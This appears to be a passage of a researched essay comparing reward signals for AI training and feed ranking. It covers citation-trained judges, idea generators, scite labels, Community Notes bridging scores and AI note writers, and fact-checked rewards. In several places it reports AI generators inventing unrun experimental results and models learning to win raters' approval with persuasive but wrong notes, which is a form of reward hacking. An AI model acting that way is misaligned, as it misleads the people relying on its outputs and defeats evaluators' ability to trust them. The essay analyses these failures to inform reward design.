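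The result could mean that important work attracts both citations and news coverage, or that the judge has learned what gets noticed. A mocking news story would presumably count as attention too. The success rate is higher than for citations, but the Altmetric pairs also had large gaps, so they may have been easier to judge.

A better argument for the judge is that it agreed with peer reviewers, who do read the papers. It picked the submission with the higher review score in 88.5% of 611 pairs from ICLR, a machine-learning conference. However, the pairs came only from the top and bottom 10% of submissions by rating, and the typical gap within a pair was 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. Such pairs are much easier to judge than two impressive papers of which one is wrong.

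The judge's written reasoning gives some idea of what it rewards. In one example it favoured Google's report on its Gemini 2.5 models, partly for their "brand power". In another it compared a report on the language model Kimi k1.5, which claimed to match or beat OpenAI's models on several benchmarks, with a paper whose proofs of correctness had passed a computer proof checker. The judge chose the Kimi report, partly for its "stronger empirical claims", and that report did have more citations. Tong and colleagues comment approvingly that the judge followed "broad community relevance, rather than overvaluing technical rigor in a niche subfield".

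That is sensible reasoning for a forecast of citations. It is more worrying in a reward, because a model trained on that reward can score higher by making strong claims than by proving modest ones. These are selected examples, though, and the judge has learned more than famous names and fashionable topics. Training still improved its accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points when both papers were linked to the same computer scientist, or when their topics were very similar.

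### Rewarding ideas for beating other ideas

The group next used the judge to train an idea generator. The generator reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper from 2025 and proposes a follow-up study, also as a title and abstract. It writes eight proposals for each paper, and the judge compares all 28 pairs. A proposal's reward is the share of the other seven that it beats.

For this step the group used a smaller judge, with four billion parameters and 77.3% accuracy. The penalty for drifting from the starting model was light, about a thirtieth of the one they used to train the judge, although they trained the generator on each of its 4,000 papers only once.

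Three other language models compared ideas the generator wrote before and after training, and voted on which would get more citations. The larger generator's new ideas won 81.5% of these comparisons. When the group repeated the training with a judge that had never learned from citation data, the new ideas still won 73.0%. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on citation data, and may come from writing proposals that language models in general rate highly.

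The published examples read like finished papers. In one, a proposed system that learns to use unfamiliar software tools "outperforms fixed-tool baselines", though nobody had built the system or run the comparison. The prompt probably encourages this, since it calls for an abstract like one for a typical academic paper, and typical abstracts report results. The untrained model's examples also contain invented results, so the problem didn't start with training. But training won't discourage invented results if the judge favours empirical claims and can't distinguish real ones from invented ones.

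### Citations per year

Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) criticise this design in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, arguing that a judge comparing unrelated abstracts can rely on surface cues, such as how authors phrase their results or how popular the topic is. They instead had a language model extract a research goal and an idea from each paper, leaving out results and claims of superiority.

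Their data came from 100,000 computer science papers published between 2010 and 2024. They divided each paper's citations by its age in years and sorted the papers into five classes. A reward model learned to predict the class from the goal and the idea, and its prediction set the reward.

| Predicted class | Citations per year | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Zero or very low | Up to 0.32 | 0 |
| Low | 0.32 to 5 | 1.25 |
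| Medium | 5 to 15 | 2.5 |
| High | 15 to 40 | 3.75 |
| Very high | 40 or more | 5 |

The reward model picked the right class 48.0% of the time and came within one class 90.6% of the time. GPT-5 picked the right class 27.7% of the time. A much simpler program, based only on which words appeared, reached 34.5% from the research goal alone and 36.2% with the idea added. For that program, at least, the choice of problem provided nearly all the information that helped predict citations. Kale's generator can't exploit this by switching to a fashionable subject, because it is given the research goal.

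The group first trained the generator to imitate the ideas in real papers, and then trained it on the reward. Three OpenAI models judged whether each new idea was at least comparable in expected impact to the idea in the real paper with the same goal. This table gives the share of ideas that passed:

| Evaluator | Untrained | After imitation | After reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.66% | 27.30% | 50.58% |
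| GPT-4.1 | 52.60% | 59.53% | 81.80% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3.45% | 4.80% | 19.90% |
| Majority vote | 30.66% | 26.61% | 51.66% |

All three evaluators preferred the ideas that came from reward training, so the direction of the change is well supported, but the pass rate is not, because GPT-4.1 passed four times as many of these ideas as GPT-5.1.

Removing results from the training data didn't entirely stop the trained generator from inventing them. In one of the five published examples, it wrote that a system for detecting fake faces achieves "state-of-the-art performance on two benchmark datasets", although the prompt had banned that phrase and any claim of good performance. One example can't establish that the reward caused this.

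These labels would put the Wakefield paper in the top class, with the maximum reward of 5, because it had 1,211 citing works after 21 years, or about 57 a year. Counting only the 94 works that affirmed it would give about 4.5 a year and a reward of 1.25. Kale's data don't include the paper because they cover only computer science and related work, but the labelling method would treat it like any other paper.

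### How much harm hostile citations could do

Both groups acknowledge that citations are an imperfect measure. Tong and colleagues mention papers whose importance is recognised late and biases that their matching can't remove. Kale and colleagues mention field norms, a paper's age, its visibility and social factors. Neither group discusses citations made to refute a paper or mentions removing retracted papers from the data.

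This omission probably makes no difference for most pairs. The closest pair that Tong's 30% rule allows would be, for example, a paper with 100 citations and one with 70. If each hostile citation counted as minus one, the more cited paper would fall behind only if more than 15 of its 100 citations were hostile, even if the other paper had no hostile citations. That share is over six times the 2.4% rate of negative citations in immunology, and disagreement seems to be rarer still in physics, which supplied most of the pairs. Labelling each citation as friendly or hostile would therefore correct very few of the judge's training examples.

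False claims that scientists cite approvingly are a bigger concern. The evidence on whether findings that fail to replicate attract extra citations is mixed. But if 5% of papers made a bold, false claim and were three times as likely as the rest to be among the most cited 1%, they would make up about 14% of that group. A judge could correctly pick the more cited paper in the great majority of pairs and still learn to treat this sort of boldness as a sign of success. Optimisation favours whatever the judge scores highest, so a rare type of idea can become common.

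Both rewards are capped, at 1 in Tong's design and 5 in Kale's, which limits this danger somewhat. But an overrated idea can still win every time it appears.

Testing an idea can show that it is wrong, but this offers less protection than it seems to in fields that rely on statistical tests. Suppose a test detects a real effect 80% of the time and reports one that doesn't exist 5% of the time. If 10% of the hypotheses scientists test are true, about 64% of their positive results will be correct. If a generator steers them towards more surprising hypotheses, of which only 2% are true, the figure falls to about 25%. Most of the positive results would then be false even if every scientist were honest and competent.

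Computer scientists can often rerun a program, and mathematicians can check a proof, so they may find errors sooner. The same reward would be riskier in medicine or psychology, where checking a result means recruiting new patients or volunteers.

### Why the evaluations would miss the problem

Nobody carried out any of the generated ideas in either project. Tong's three evaluators, like the judge, had to predict which of two ideas would get more citations. If the generator had learned to make bold claims that attract citations, the evaluators would have been right to vote for its ideas, and its win rate would have risen. OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT-4o when it used users' approval as both a reward and a test.

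Kale and colleagues tried to avoid this circularity by asking evaluators about scientific contribution, technical soundness and feasibility, and by telling them to choose "not impactful" when in doubt. These are better criteria, but the evaluators still had only a paragraph of text to judge by. They also saw the real paper's citation class and were told to demand more of the new idea if that class was high. A false but highly cited paper would therefore have set a high standard for the new idea.

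Language models do not reliably notice problems in published research. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026) describes earlier work in which ChatGPT wrote quality reports on retracted articles without mentioning the retraction or the relevant problems. Exaggeration may also raise a paper's score. *Can Large Language Models Be Trusted Paper Reviewers?* (2025) reports that a model reviewer's average score for a paper rose from 85.8 to 88.4 when exaggerated statements were added. This is weak evidence, because the test used only one paper, five times in each version.

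### A test with failed and retracted papers

A fairly cheap experiment could test whether training on citation counts makes a judge favour unsound work. Researchers would collect papers that failed to replicate, or that journals retracted for error or fabricated data, and match each with a sound paper on the same subject from the same year and journal. They would show the judge both titles and abstracts, with any "Retracted" label removed, and record how often it picked the unsound paper.

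The important comparison is between the judge before and after citation training. If it picked the unsound paper 50% of the time before and 60% after, the citation data would be the likely cause of the increase. If both figures were 60%, the preference would have come from somewhere else, perhaps the appeal of a striking abstract.

It would help to repeat the test with pairs that also had similar citation counts. In the first version, the judge, which learned to predict citations, might pick unsound papers only because they really did have more of them. If it still preferred unsound papers in the second version, it would be overestimating how many citations they get.

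The 80 papers in Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's study are too few for this, because 80 pairs give a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. Woo and Walsh's set of 2,123 retracted articles could reduce the margin to about two points, although some were retracted for plagiarism and would have to be excluded.

The judge would also need training in the right fields. On 160 pairs of biology papers, Tong's 30-billion-parameter judge scored 70.6%, only 5.6 points higher than before training. A null result in psychology from a judge trained mostly on physics would be weak evidence, so a group running the test would do better to train a new judge on citations from psychology or medicine first.

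Another check would be to write a cautious and a bold version of one abstract, with the same findings, and see which the judge rates higher. Both are equally true, so any consistent difference must come from the wording.

Nobody seems to have published a test like this on a judge trained on citations. The nearest published work is Thelwall's *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026). Thelwall gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles and asked whether each had been retracted. The models wrongly answered no in 82% to 88% of cases. When they correctly answered yes, their reasons were often wrong, even if detailed. There were only 28 false positives in a set of 34,070 articles that had not been retracted.

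Thelwall tested whether models recognise retractions, not whether they choose retracted papers over sound ones. But the result makes the proposed experiment easier to interpret, because if models seldom recognise even notorious retractions, memory is unlikely to explain much of a judge's choices.

### Learning taste from other signals

A developer can also train an idea generator without citations. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a separate generator for each of five raters, two PhD researchers and three language models. Each rated 2,000 ideas written in response to 400 real requests for research ideas. The PhD researchers used a scale from −2 to 2, so a researcher who hated an idea lowered its score.

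For each researcher, a reward model trained on their ratings predicted those ratings better than models trained on anyone else's. In one case, the model trained on a PhD researcher's ratings matched that person's ordering of pairs of ideas 80% of the time, compared with 46% for the model trained on ratings from Claude Haiku 4.5. So there may be no single scientific taste to learn, and a reward model trained on citations would average over people who want quite different things.

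The design also guards against some faults of the citation-based projects. Gu and colleagues warn that a generator could earn high rewards through polished descriptions or "unsupported claims of completed experiments". Before the reward model scores an idea, another model rewrites it in plain language so that promotional wording doesn't raise the score. A further model checks novelty, feasibility, significance and coherence, and deducts points if the idea misrepresents earlier work or presents expected outcomes as established results.

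These quality checks seem to matter more than the learned taste. GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the three model researchers, preferred the full system's ideas in 69 of 76 comparisons with a version without the quality checks. It preferred them in 51 of 76 comparisons with a version without the reward model trained on its own ratings, and in 45 of 76 with a version without the plain rewriting.

The evidence from people is weaker. The two PhD researchers preferred their own generator's ideas to GPT-4.1's in 19 and 17 of 30 comparisons, which could easily be chance. A personal rating is also still an approval signal, so a researcher with a mistaken pet theory would get a generator that keeps proposing studies based on it. Gu and colleagues accept that assessing the ideas' scientific impact would require carrying out the studies.

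Journal prestige is another possible signal. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) labels studies in eight fields by the tier of the journal that published them. The label reflects the judgment of the editors and reviewers who accepted a paper rather than the people who cite it, so a critic can't raise a paper's tier by attacking it. But if Serra-Garcia and Gneezy are right that journals accept weaker evidence for more interesting results, a model trained on journal tiers would learn the same preference.

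A reward can also depend on doing the research. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), AI agents try to reproduce a published result with limited time and computing power. A language model grades each attempt against criteria that the agent can't see, including experimental design, good scientific practice and faithfulness to the original paper. An agent can't score well by writing an exciting abstract. However, the grader also uses the original paper's figure as a guide. If that figure is wrong, an agent may lose marks for running the experiment properly and getting a different result.

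## Ways to score content without rewarding provocation

The most direct way to fix a citation count is to identify hostile citations and stop counting them in the paper's favour. This accounts for whether a citation is favourable or critical, but it can't expose an error that no citing author has noticed.

### Labels for citations

The commercial service scite uses software that reads the sentence containing a citation and the sentences on either side, then labels the citation "supporting", "contrasting" or "mentioning". Its creators report that on average 92.6% of citations are mentioning, 6.5% supporting and 0.8% contrasting.

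A score based on the "supporting" and "contrasting" labels would depend on very few citations. A typical paper with 100 citations would have six or seven supporting ones and perhaps one contrasting one, so about 89% of the citations that took a side would be supporting. One more contrasting citation would lower that share to about 78%.

In *Evaluating the Accuracy of scite, a Smart Citation Index* (2023), the librarians Bakker, Theis-Mahon and Brown compared scite's labels for citations with their own. They examined 313 citations of retracted pharmacy papers in systematic reviews, which pool the existing studies on a question. Scite had labelled only 98 of them, because it had no record of the others or lacked the full text. It labelled two of the 98 as supporting and 96 as mentioning. The librarians judged 42 to be supporting, 39 mentioning and 17 contrasting, so by their reading scite had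 missed all 17 critical citations.

Rife, Nicholson and colleagues, who work for scite's owner, answered in *Reply to Bakker et al* (2025) that the librarians had used different definitions from scite's. Bakker and colleagues had labelled a citation "contrasting" if it mentioned the retraction or raised concerns about the research. scite uses that label only if the citing authors present evidence or an argument against the claim. In one of Rife's examples, scite labels a sentence calling Wakefield's study "now-discredited" as "mentioning" because the sentence offers no new evidence.

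This is a fair defence of the software, but it makes the labels less useful for correcting a citation count. Many of the works that Suelzer and colleagues classed as negative towards the Wakefield paper would presumably be neutral under scite's rule. The labels suit a reader who wants to find studies that tested a claim, which is close to Garfield's original purpose for a citation index.

If hostile citations are subtracted from a paper's count, a correct but unpopular paper could get a negative score even when every citation is labelled correctly. Researchers could also lower a rival paper's score by criticising it, whereas under a plain count their citation would raise it, and a critical sentence takes almost no effort to write. Showing the labels beside the count, without combining them, would give readers the information and give rivals less to exploit.

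### Dislikes and reports

Social media companies can collect negative labels more easily, because users can hide or report posts. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop attended by staff from seven large platforms, along with published research and leaked company documents. In one test, Facebook trained a model to predict dislikes from signals such as clicks on the X in a post's corner, and used it in ranking. Users became 3.3% more likely to say posts were worth their time, and the prevalence of "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8% to 10%.

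Negative feedback is scarce, however. Facebook found that people used negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. For the two to have equal total influence, each dislike would need the weight of 200 likes, and 50 people acting together could then cancel 10,000 likes. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which Twitter users described reporting posts to help themselves or a cause. Platforms try to limit such manipulation by capping the effect of reports or giving each user a trust score. Facebook avoided this risk by giving the angry reaction zero weight rather than a negative weight.

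A dislike also doesn't show whether the user objected to a post because it was false or because it was unwelcome. Ranking disliked posts lower can reduce the reward for provocation, but it can also push down an accurate report that many people would rather not see.

### Asking people what they value

Reactions come only from people who choose to react, while a survey can reach a random sample of everyone who saw a post. Facebook asks some users whether a post was worth their time, and Instagram asks whether a video was entertaining or funny. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used surveys of this kind.

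Users answer very few surveys, so platforms train models to predict the missing answers. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. If both follow a bell curve, a typical post in the top tenth by predicted answer would get a better actual answer than only about 64% of all posts. Individual answers are noisy, though, so the models may be better at predicting a post's average rating than one person's answer.

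Even weak predictions can help. When Facebook added predictions of whether users would call a post "worth your time" to its ranking of political posts in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12% over a 15-day test. Users may regret reading sensational posts, some of which are false, even if they can't identify most misinformation.

Survey results also depend on the question. Workshop participants found large differences between answers to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose the second question because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. If so, the survey partly gave Facebook a more acceptable reason to demote posts it already considered bad.

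Companies worry that moving away from ranking by engagement will lose them users, and short experiments tend to support this. Facebook removed several quality measures, including its clickbait score, from the ranking for a randomly chosen group of users. After a month these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. On YouTube, watch time fell by 0.5% three weeks after the company demoted "trashy" videos, but recovered within three months. Platforms usually test a new feature for one or two weeks, and a test that short would have favoured the wrong choice in both cases.

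There is less evidence for surveys themselves. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models was associated with better long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence of this.

Surveys reduce the reward for provocation because annoyed users can say so, and each answer counts once, however strong the annoyance. Surveys do much less to discourage falsehood. When Milli and colleagues ranked posts by users' stated preferences, anger fell, but the feed seemed to contain more of what users already believed. A chatbot company could survey a random sample of users to avoid giving extra weight to enthusiasts, but people who enjoy sycophancy would still rate it highly.

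### How Community Notes scores a note

A bridging score rewards approval from people who usually disagree. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes perhaps the simplest version, which ranks each item by its lowest approval rate in any group. With two groups, an item approved by 90% of one and 20% of the other scores 20%.

The largest system based on this idea is Community Notes on X, which Twitter launched in 2021 as Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes that correct or add context to posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X shows a note to the public only if it scores well enough on a model that predicts each rating as

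predicted rating = constant + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

The constant reflects how generous ratings are in general, and the rater term reflects how generous this rater is. The product of the two viewpoints is positive when the rater and note lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways. The note term is the approval that remains after the model accounts for these factors, and it serves as the note's helpfulness score.

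Suppose 90 left-wing and 10 right-wing people rate three notes. Left-wing raters have a viewpoint of −1 and right-wing raters +1, the constant is 0.3, and all raters are equally generous.

| Note | Left camp's average | Right camp's average | Average of all raters | Note's viewpoint | Note term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.92 | −0.40 | 0.30 |
| Balanced | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.79 | −0.05 | 0.45 |
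| Lopsided | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.95 | −0.25 | 0.45 |

For the partisan note, the left camp's ratings require 0.3 + note term − note's viewpoint = 1.0, and the right camp's require 0.3 + note term + note's viewpoint = 0.2. Adding the two equations gives a note term of 0.30. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the basic rule for showing a note as a note term above 0.4 and a viewpoint between −0.5 and 0.5. The partisan note fails because its note term is too low, although its plain average is much higher than the balanced note's. The left camp's size doesn't help the note, because the note term here depends on each camp's average rating and not on how many raters it has.

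A note's author can't gain by angering the other side. If the right camp's average rating of the balanced note fell from 0.7 to 0.2, its note term would drop by 0.25 and X would not show the note. But the rule is more lenient than ranking notes by the lowest approval from either camp. The lopsided note gets the same note term as the balanced one because the left camp's high ratings offset the right camp's lower ones.

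The real system estimates everyone's viewpoint from past ratings, without labels for who belongs to which camp, so people who rate the same notes alike get similar numbers. It also pulls every estimate towards zero unless enough ratings outweigh the pull, so in practice a note needs about ten ratings before X will show it.

Community Notes scores notes, not the posts they are attached to, so an infuriating post can still rise in the feed. A platform could score posts the same way. Cunningham and colleagues describe a 2020 Facebook study of comments, which found that content tended to be of much higher quality when it drew engagement from a politically diverse audience. But a platform that copied this would have to count approval rather than all engagement, because a post that delights one party and draws furious replies from the other also has a diverse audience.

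### Accuracy, speed and coverage

The notes that X shows are mostly good. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found 97% of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate, and a finding that reposts fall by 46% once a note appears.

Most notes arrive late. Truong and colleagues report an average delay of 26 hours for notes published up to January 2025. *Beyond the Crowd* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports that on health posts, someone writes the first note after a median of 10.4 hours, and raters take another 7.2 hours to reach a verdict. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that a note attached within 12 hours halves reposts, while one attached after about 48 hours reduces them by less than 10%.

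Of the 437,396 notes examined in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026), only 10.0% reached the public, and 30.2% of those later disappeared as more ratings came in. Truong and colleagues cite a study in which 74% of misleading posts that had an accurate note never displayed it.

In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) collected 29,294 posts that X users had asked Grok to verify and found that only 3.3% displayed a Community Note. Not all of the posts needed correcting, since Grok judged about half of those on which it gave a clear verdict to be true. But Community Notes doesn't help readers who doubt a true post. Volunteers wrote 2,981 notes confirming posts in the sample, and X's rules don't allow any of them to be displayed. The system therefore has no way to reward a post for being accurate, although it can penalise some false ones.

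### When the camps agree on something false

A bridging score measures agreement between people who usually disagree. This is better evidence than agreement within one camp because partisan errors tend to cancel out, but both camps can share a mistake. The pleasing falsehood in the three-item example would score well if people in both camps liked it.

Wu and colleagues used AI judges to check 634 health notes that raters had found helpful. The judges tested whether each note used relevant evidence, represented its sources correctly, and helped the reader. Only 73% of the notes passed all three tests. Wu and colleagues conclude that raters often mistake fluent writing for accuracy. This figure may be lower than the 97% for vaccine notes because the AI judges erred, or because some notes failed on relevance or helpfulness without containing a false statement.

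The definition of a camp also affects which notes appear. X's model places everyone on a single line, which in practice runs from left to right. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and gave each person and note a position on a second line. They interpret this line as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets, and it is largely independent of party. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided left from right, X had published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement on the second line, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most.

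Two people with the same politics may disagree completely about whether to trust a health agency, but X's model gives a note no credit for persuading both of them. Andreou and Sirivianos caution that some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful. Their result also suggests how a true correction could fail, since a note that relies on official statistics may never persuade people who distrust officials.

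Raters may also start to agree because they are rewarded for it. In September 2022 Twitter began scoring volunteers on whether their ratings matched the eventual verdict, and required a minimum score before they could write notes. Alimohammadi and colleagues found that the share of raters on the minority side then fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and that those who remained moved towards the centre. People who had been rating before the change shifted more than newcomers, as one would expect if they were adapting to the rule. But Twitter also changed owners that October, and a before-and-after comparison can't fully separate the effects of the two events.

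A small group can block good content by withholding the agreement that a bridging score requires. Truong and colleagues ran X's published code on simulated ratings. When every rater judged every note, the system failed to publish only 1.3% of the helpful ones. With ratings as sparse as the real ones, it failed to publish more than 40% under every condition they tried. When about 12% of raters consistently marked down helpful notes, even without coordinating, it published none of them. The real system has extra safeguards and these raters were artificial, so the exact threshold means little. Still, a bridging score discourages provocation partly by giving each side something close to a veto, which people can also use to block accurate content.

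### Training AI to write notes

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include members of X's team, proposes letting language models write notes while only people decide which ones appear. It also proposes training the models on the ratings. A reward model would predict how various types of user would rate a draft, and a program would calculate the note term from those predictions and use it as the reward.

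Li and colleagues call this "reinforcement learning from community feedback". Tong and colleagues use the same name for their training on citation counts, but a hostile citation still raises a paper's count, whereas a hostile reader lowers the predicted note term in Li and colleagues' reward.

Li and colleagues warn that, under the proposal, a model trained to maximise helpfulness ratings could learn to write persuasive, neutral-sounding notes that are wrong, and to assemble convincing evidence for almost any claim. They also fear that notes could become bland and raters overworked.

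X opened Community Notes to AI writers in September 2025. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran an AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 notes that people wrote on the same posts. They told it to look for sources across the political spectrum, but did not train it on ratings. Raters on the left, right and centre all preferred its notes to the human ones on average. Those in the centre scored its notes about 0.10 higher on the 0-to-1 scale, and the advantage shrank among people with stronger views.

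Raters can tick reasons for their scores, and these show why the AI notes had an advantage. On posts that had both kinds of note, raters praised the sources in 58.2% of favourable ratings for the AI notes and 51.2% of those for the human notes. In unfavourable or lukewarm ratings, they called the AI notes argumentative or biased 15.4% of the time, compared with 22.3% for the human notes. But they called the AI notes incorrect in 24.0% of these ratings and the human notes in 22.6%, a difference that could easily be chance. Raters preferred the AI notes mainly for their sources and tone, which are also what a model trained to please raters would be likely to improve first.

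Miller and colleagues, who run Community Notes, have since built an AI writer that does learn from ratings. It uses a version of Grok further trained on what people had found helpful, though their description is too general to tell how closely the method follows Li's proposal. In June 2026 this writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X showed, while using only 22% of the ratings. When it and another writer both proposed a note for a post, it was first 60% of the time. The number of notes shown each day has risen by 86% since AI writers arrived, which substantially addresses the complaints about speed and coverage.

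Miller and colleagues report how often raters approved of the notes, not how often the notes were correct, so the approval figures would also have gone up if the writer had learned to mislead raters. Wu and colleagues found that AI notes beat human ones on correctness. This is encouraging, but those notes came from other models that had not been trained on X's ratings in this way.

The writer also has a component that predicts which posts will end up with a successful note and skips many of the others. Another component deletes a note after as few as three ratings if the note seems likely to fail. X encourages this selectivity by letting an AI writer with a net success rate of 10% submit up to 50 notes a day, and one with 20% submit up to 500. The quotas save volunteers' time, but they reward a writer for avoiding posts on which the camps won't agree.

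Volunteers' time is already short. According to *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026), the number of proposed notes rose 1.59-fold between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while ratings per note fell by 35%. Multiplied together, these figures imply that the total number of ratings hardly changed, even though there were more notes to check.

### Moving hostile posts down the feed

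All the fixes so far depend on how people respond to a post. A platform can instead examine the post itself, which lets it act even on attacks that the audience enjoys.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested this on X without the company's help. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between parties. Posts that expressed at least four of them counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

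After three days with an ordinary feed, participants spent a week in one of two experiments. In the first, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed for half the participants, which cut their exposure by 91%. In the second, it added hostile posts that matched participants' own politics for half the participants, which raised their exposure by 23%. The other half of each group kept their usual feed.

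Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) before and after the experiment. Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues describe each change as similar in size to about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but not in the survey afterwards.

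Two degrees is a small change, and the uncertainty range for the first experiment is 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. But the change came from only one week and, in the second experiment, from posts written by the participants' own side. The Facebook and Instagram trials of a chronological feed found no detectable effect on polarisation, probably because such a feed changes many things at once, while this extension targeted only hostility.

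Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on time spent, likes or reshares, which suggests that a platform could alter its feed this way without losing much engagement, but the study was too small to be sure. In the first experiment, people with the altered feed reshared 0.46% of posts, compared with 0.74% in the control group. If that drop is real, it would worry any company that ranks by shares.

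Reranking by content addresses provocation but has almost no bearing on truth. It wouldn't demote a polite falsehood, but it might demote an accurate but furious report of election fraud. Whoever lists the hostile attitudes and decides how many are too many also gains a good deal of power over political speech. Like the chronological-feed trials, the experiment can't show how authors would respond, and it doesn't test the method as a training reward. A language model penalised for hostility might learn to be civil, or it might learn forms of contempt that the classifier doesn't detect.

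### Rewards checked against known answers

The remaining option is to reward correct answers instead of asking people to rate them. Tong and colleagues call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program scores the model by comparing its answer with a known solution, running its code against tests, or passing its proof to a formal checker. The method has produced large gains in mathematics and programming, and it also made models less misleading in the experiments by Wen's team.

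These rewards address the fault that signs, surveys and bridging scores leave largely untouched. A wrong answer to a sum earns nothing, however many people like it. But these rewards don't discourage provocation by themselves, and the result depends on how a developer combines them with other scores. If a correct answer earns a bonus of 50 points on top of an engagement score, the true item in the three-item example would rise from 40 points to 90, and the provocative falsehood would still win with 115. If false answers get zero regardless of engagement, the true item wins, but the reward would still favour the most annoying answer among those that are true.

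Most of what people argue about online can't be scored against a known correct answer. Wack and Warren cite a test in which professional fact-checkers judged 188 posts, and two fact-checkers gave the same verdict only 59.3% of the time. Grok agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, nearly as often as a second professional did. A reward based on such verdicts would depend partly on which checker was used. An answer can also mislead by omission, even if a checker confirms every sentence.

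Replacing fact-checkers with a panel of AI judges doesn't solve this. *JuryProbe* (2026) gives examples in which three judges working from memory all accepted a claim that the researchers had altered. One altered claim gave the release date of the film *Pacific Rim* as 14 July 2013. All three judges rejected it when given a trusted source with the correct date, 12 July. These are selected cases and don't show how often this happens, but a developer who relied on disagreement among the judges to flag doubtful answers would have missed them all.

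With a good source, AI judges can check far more than arithmetic and code, but the reward is only as reliable as the source. A developer who used The Lancet as the trusted reference in 1999 would have rewarded a model for repeating Wakefield's claim.
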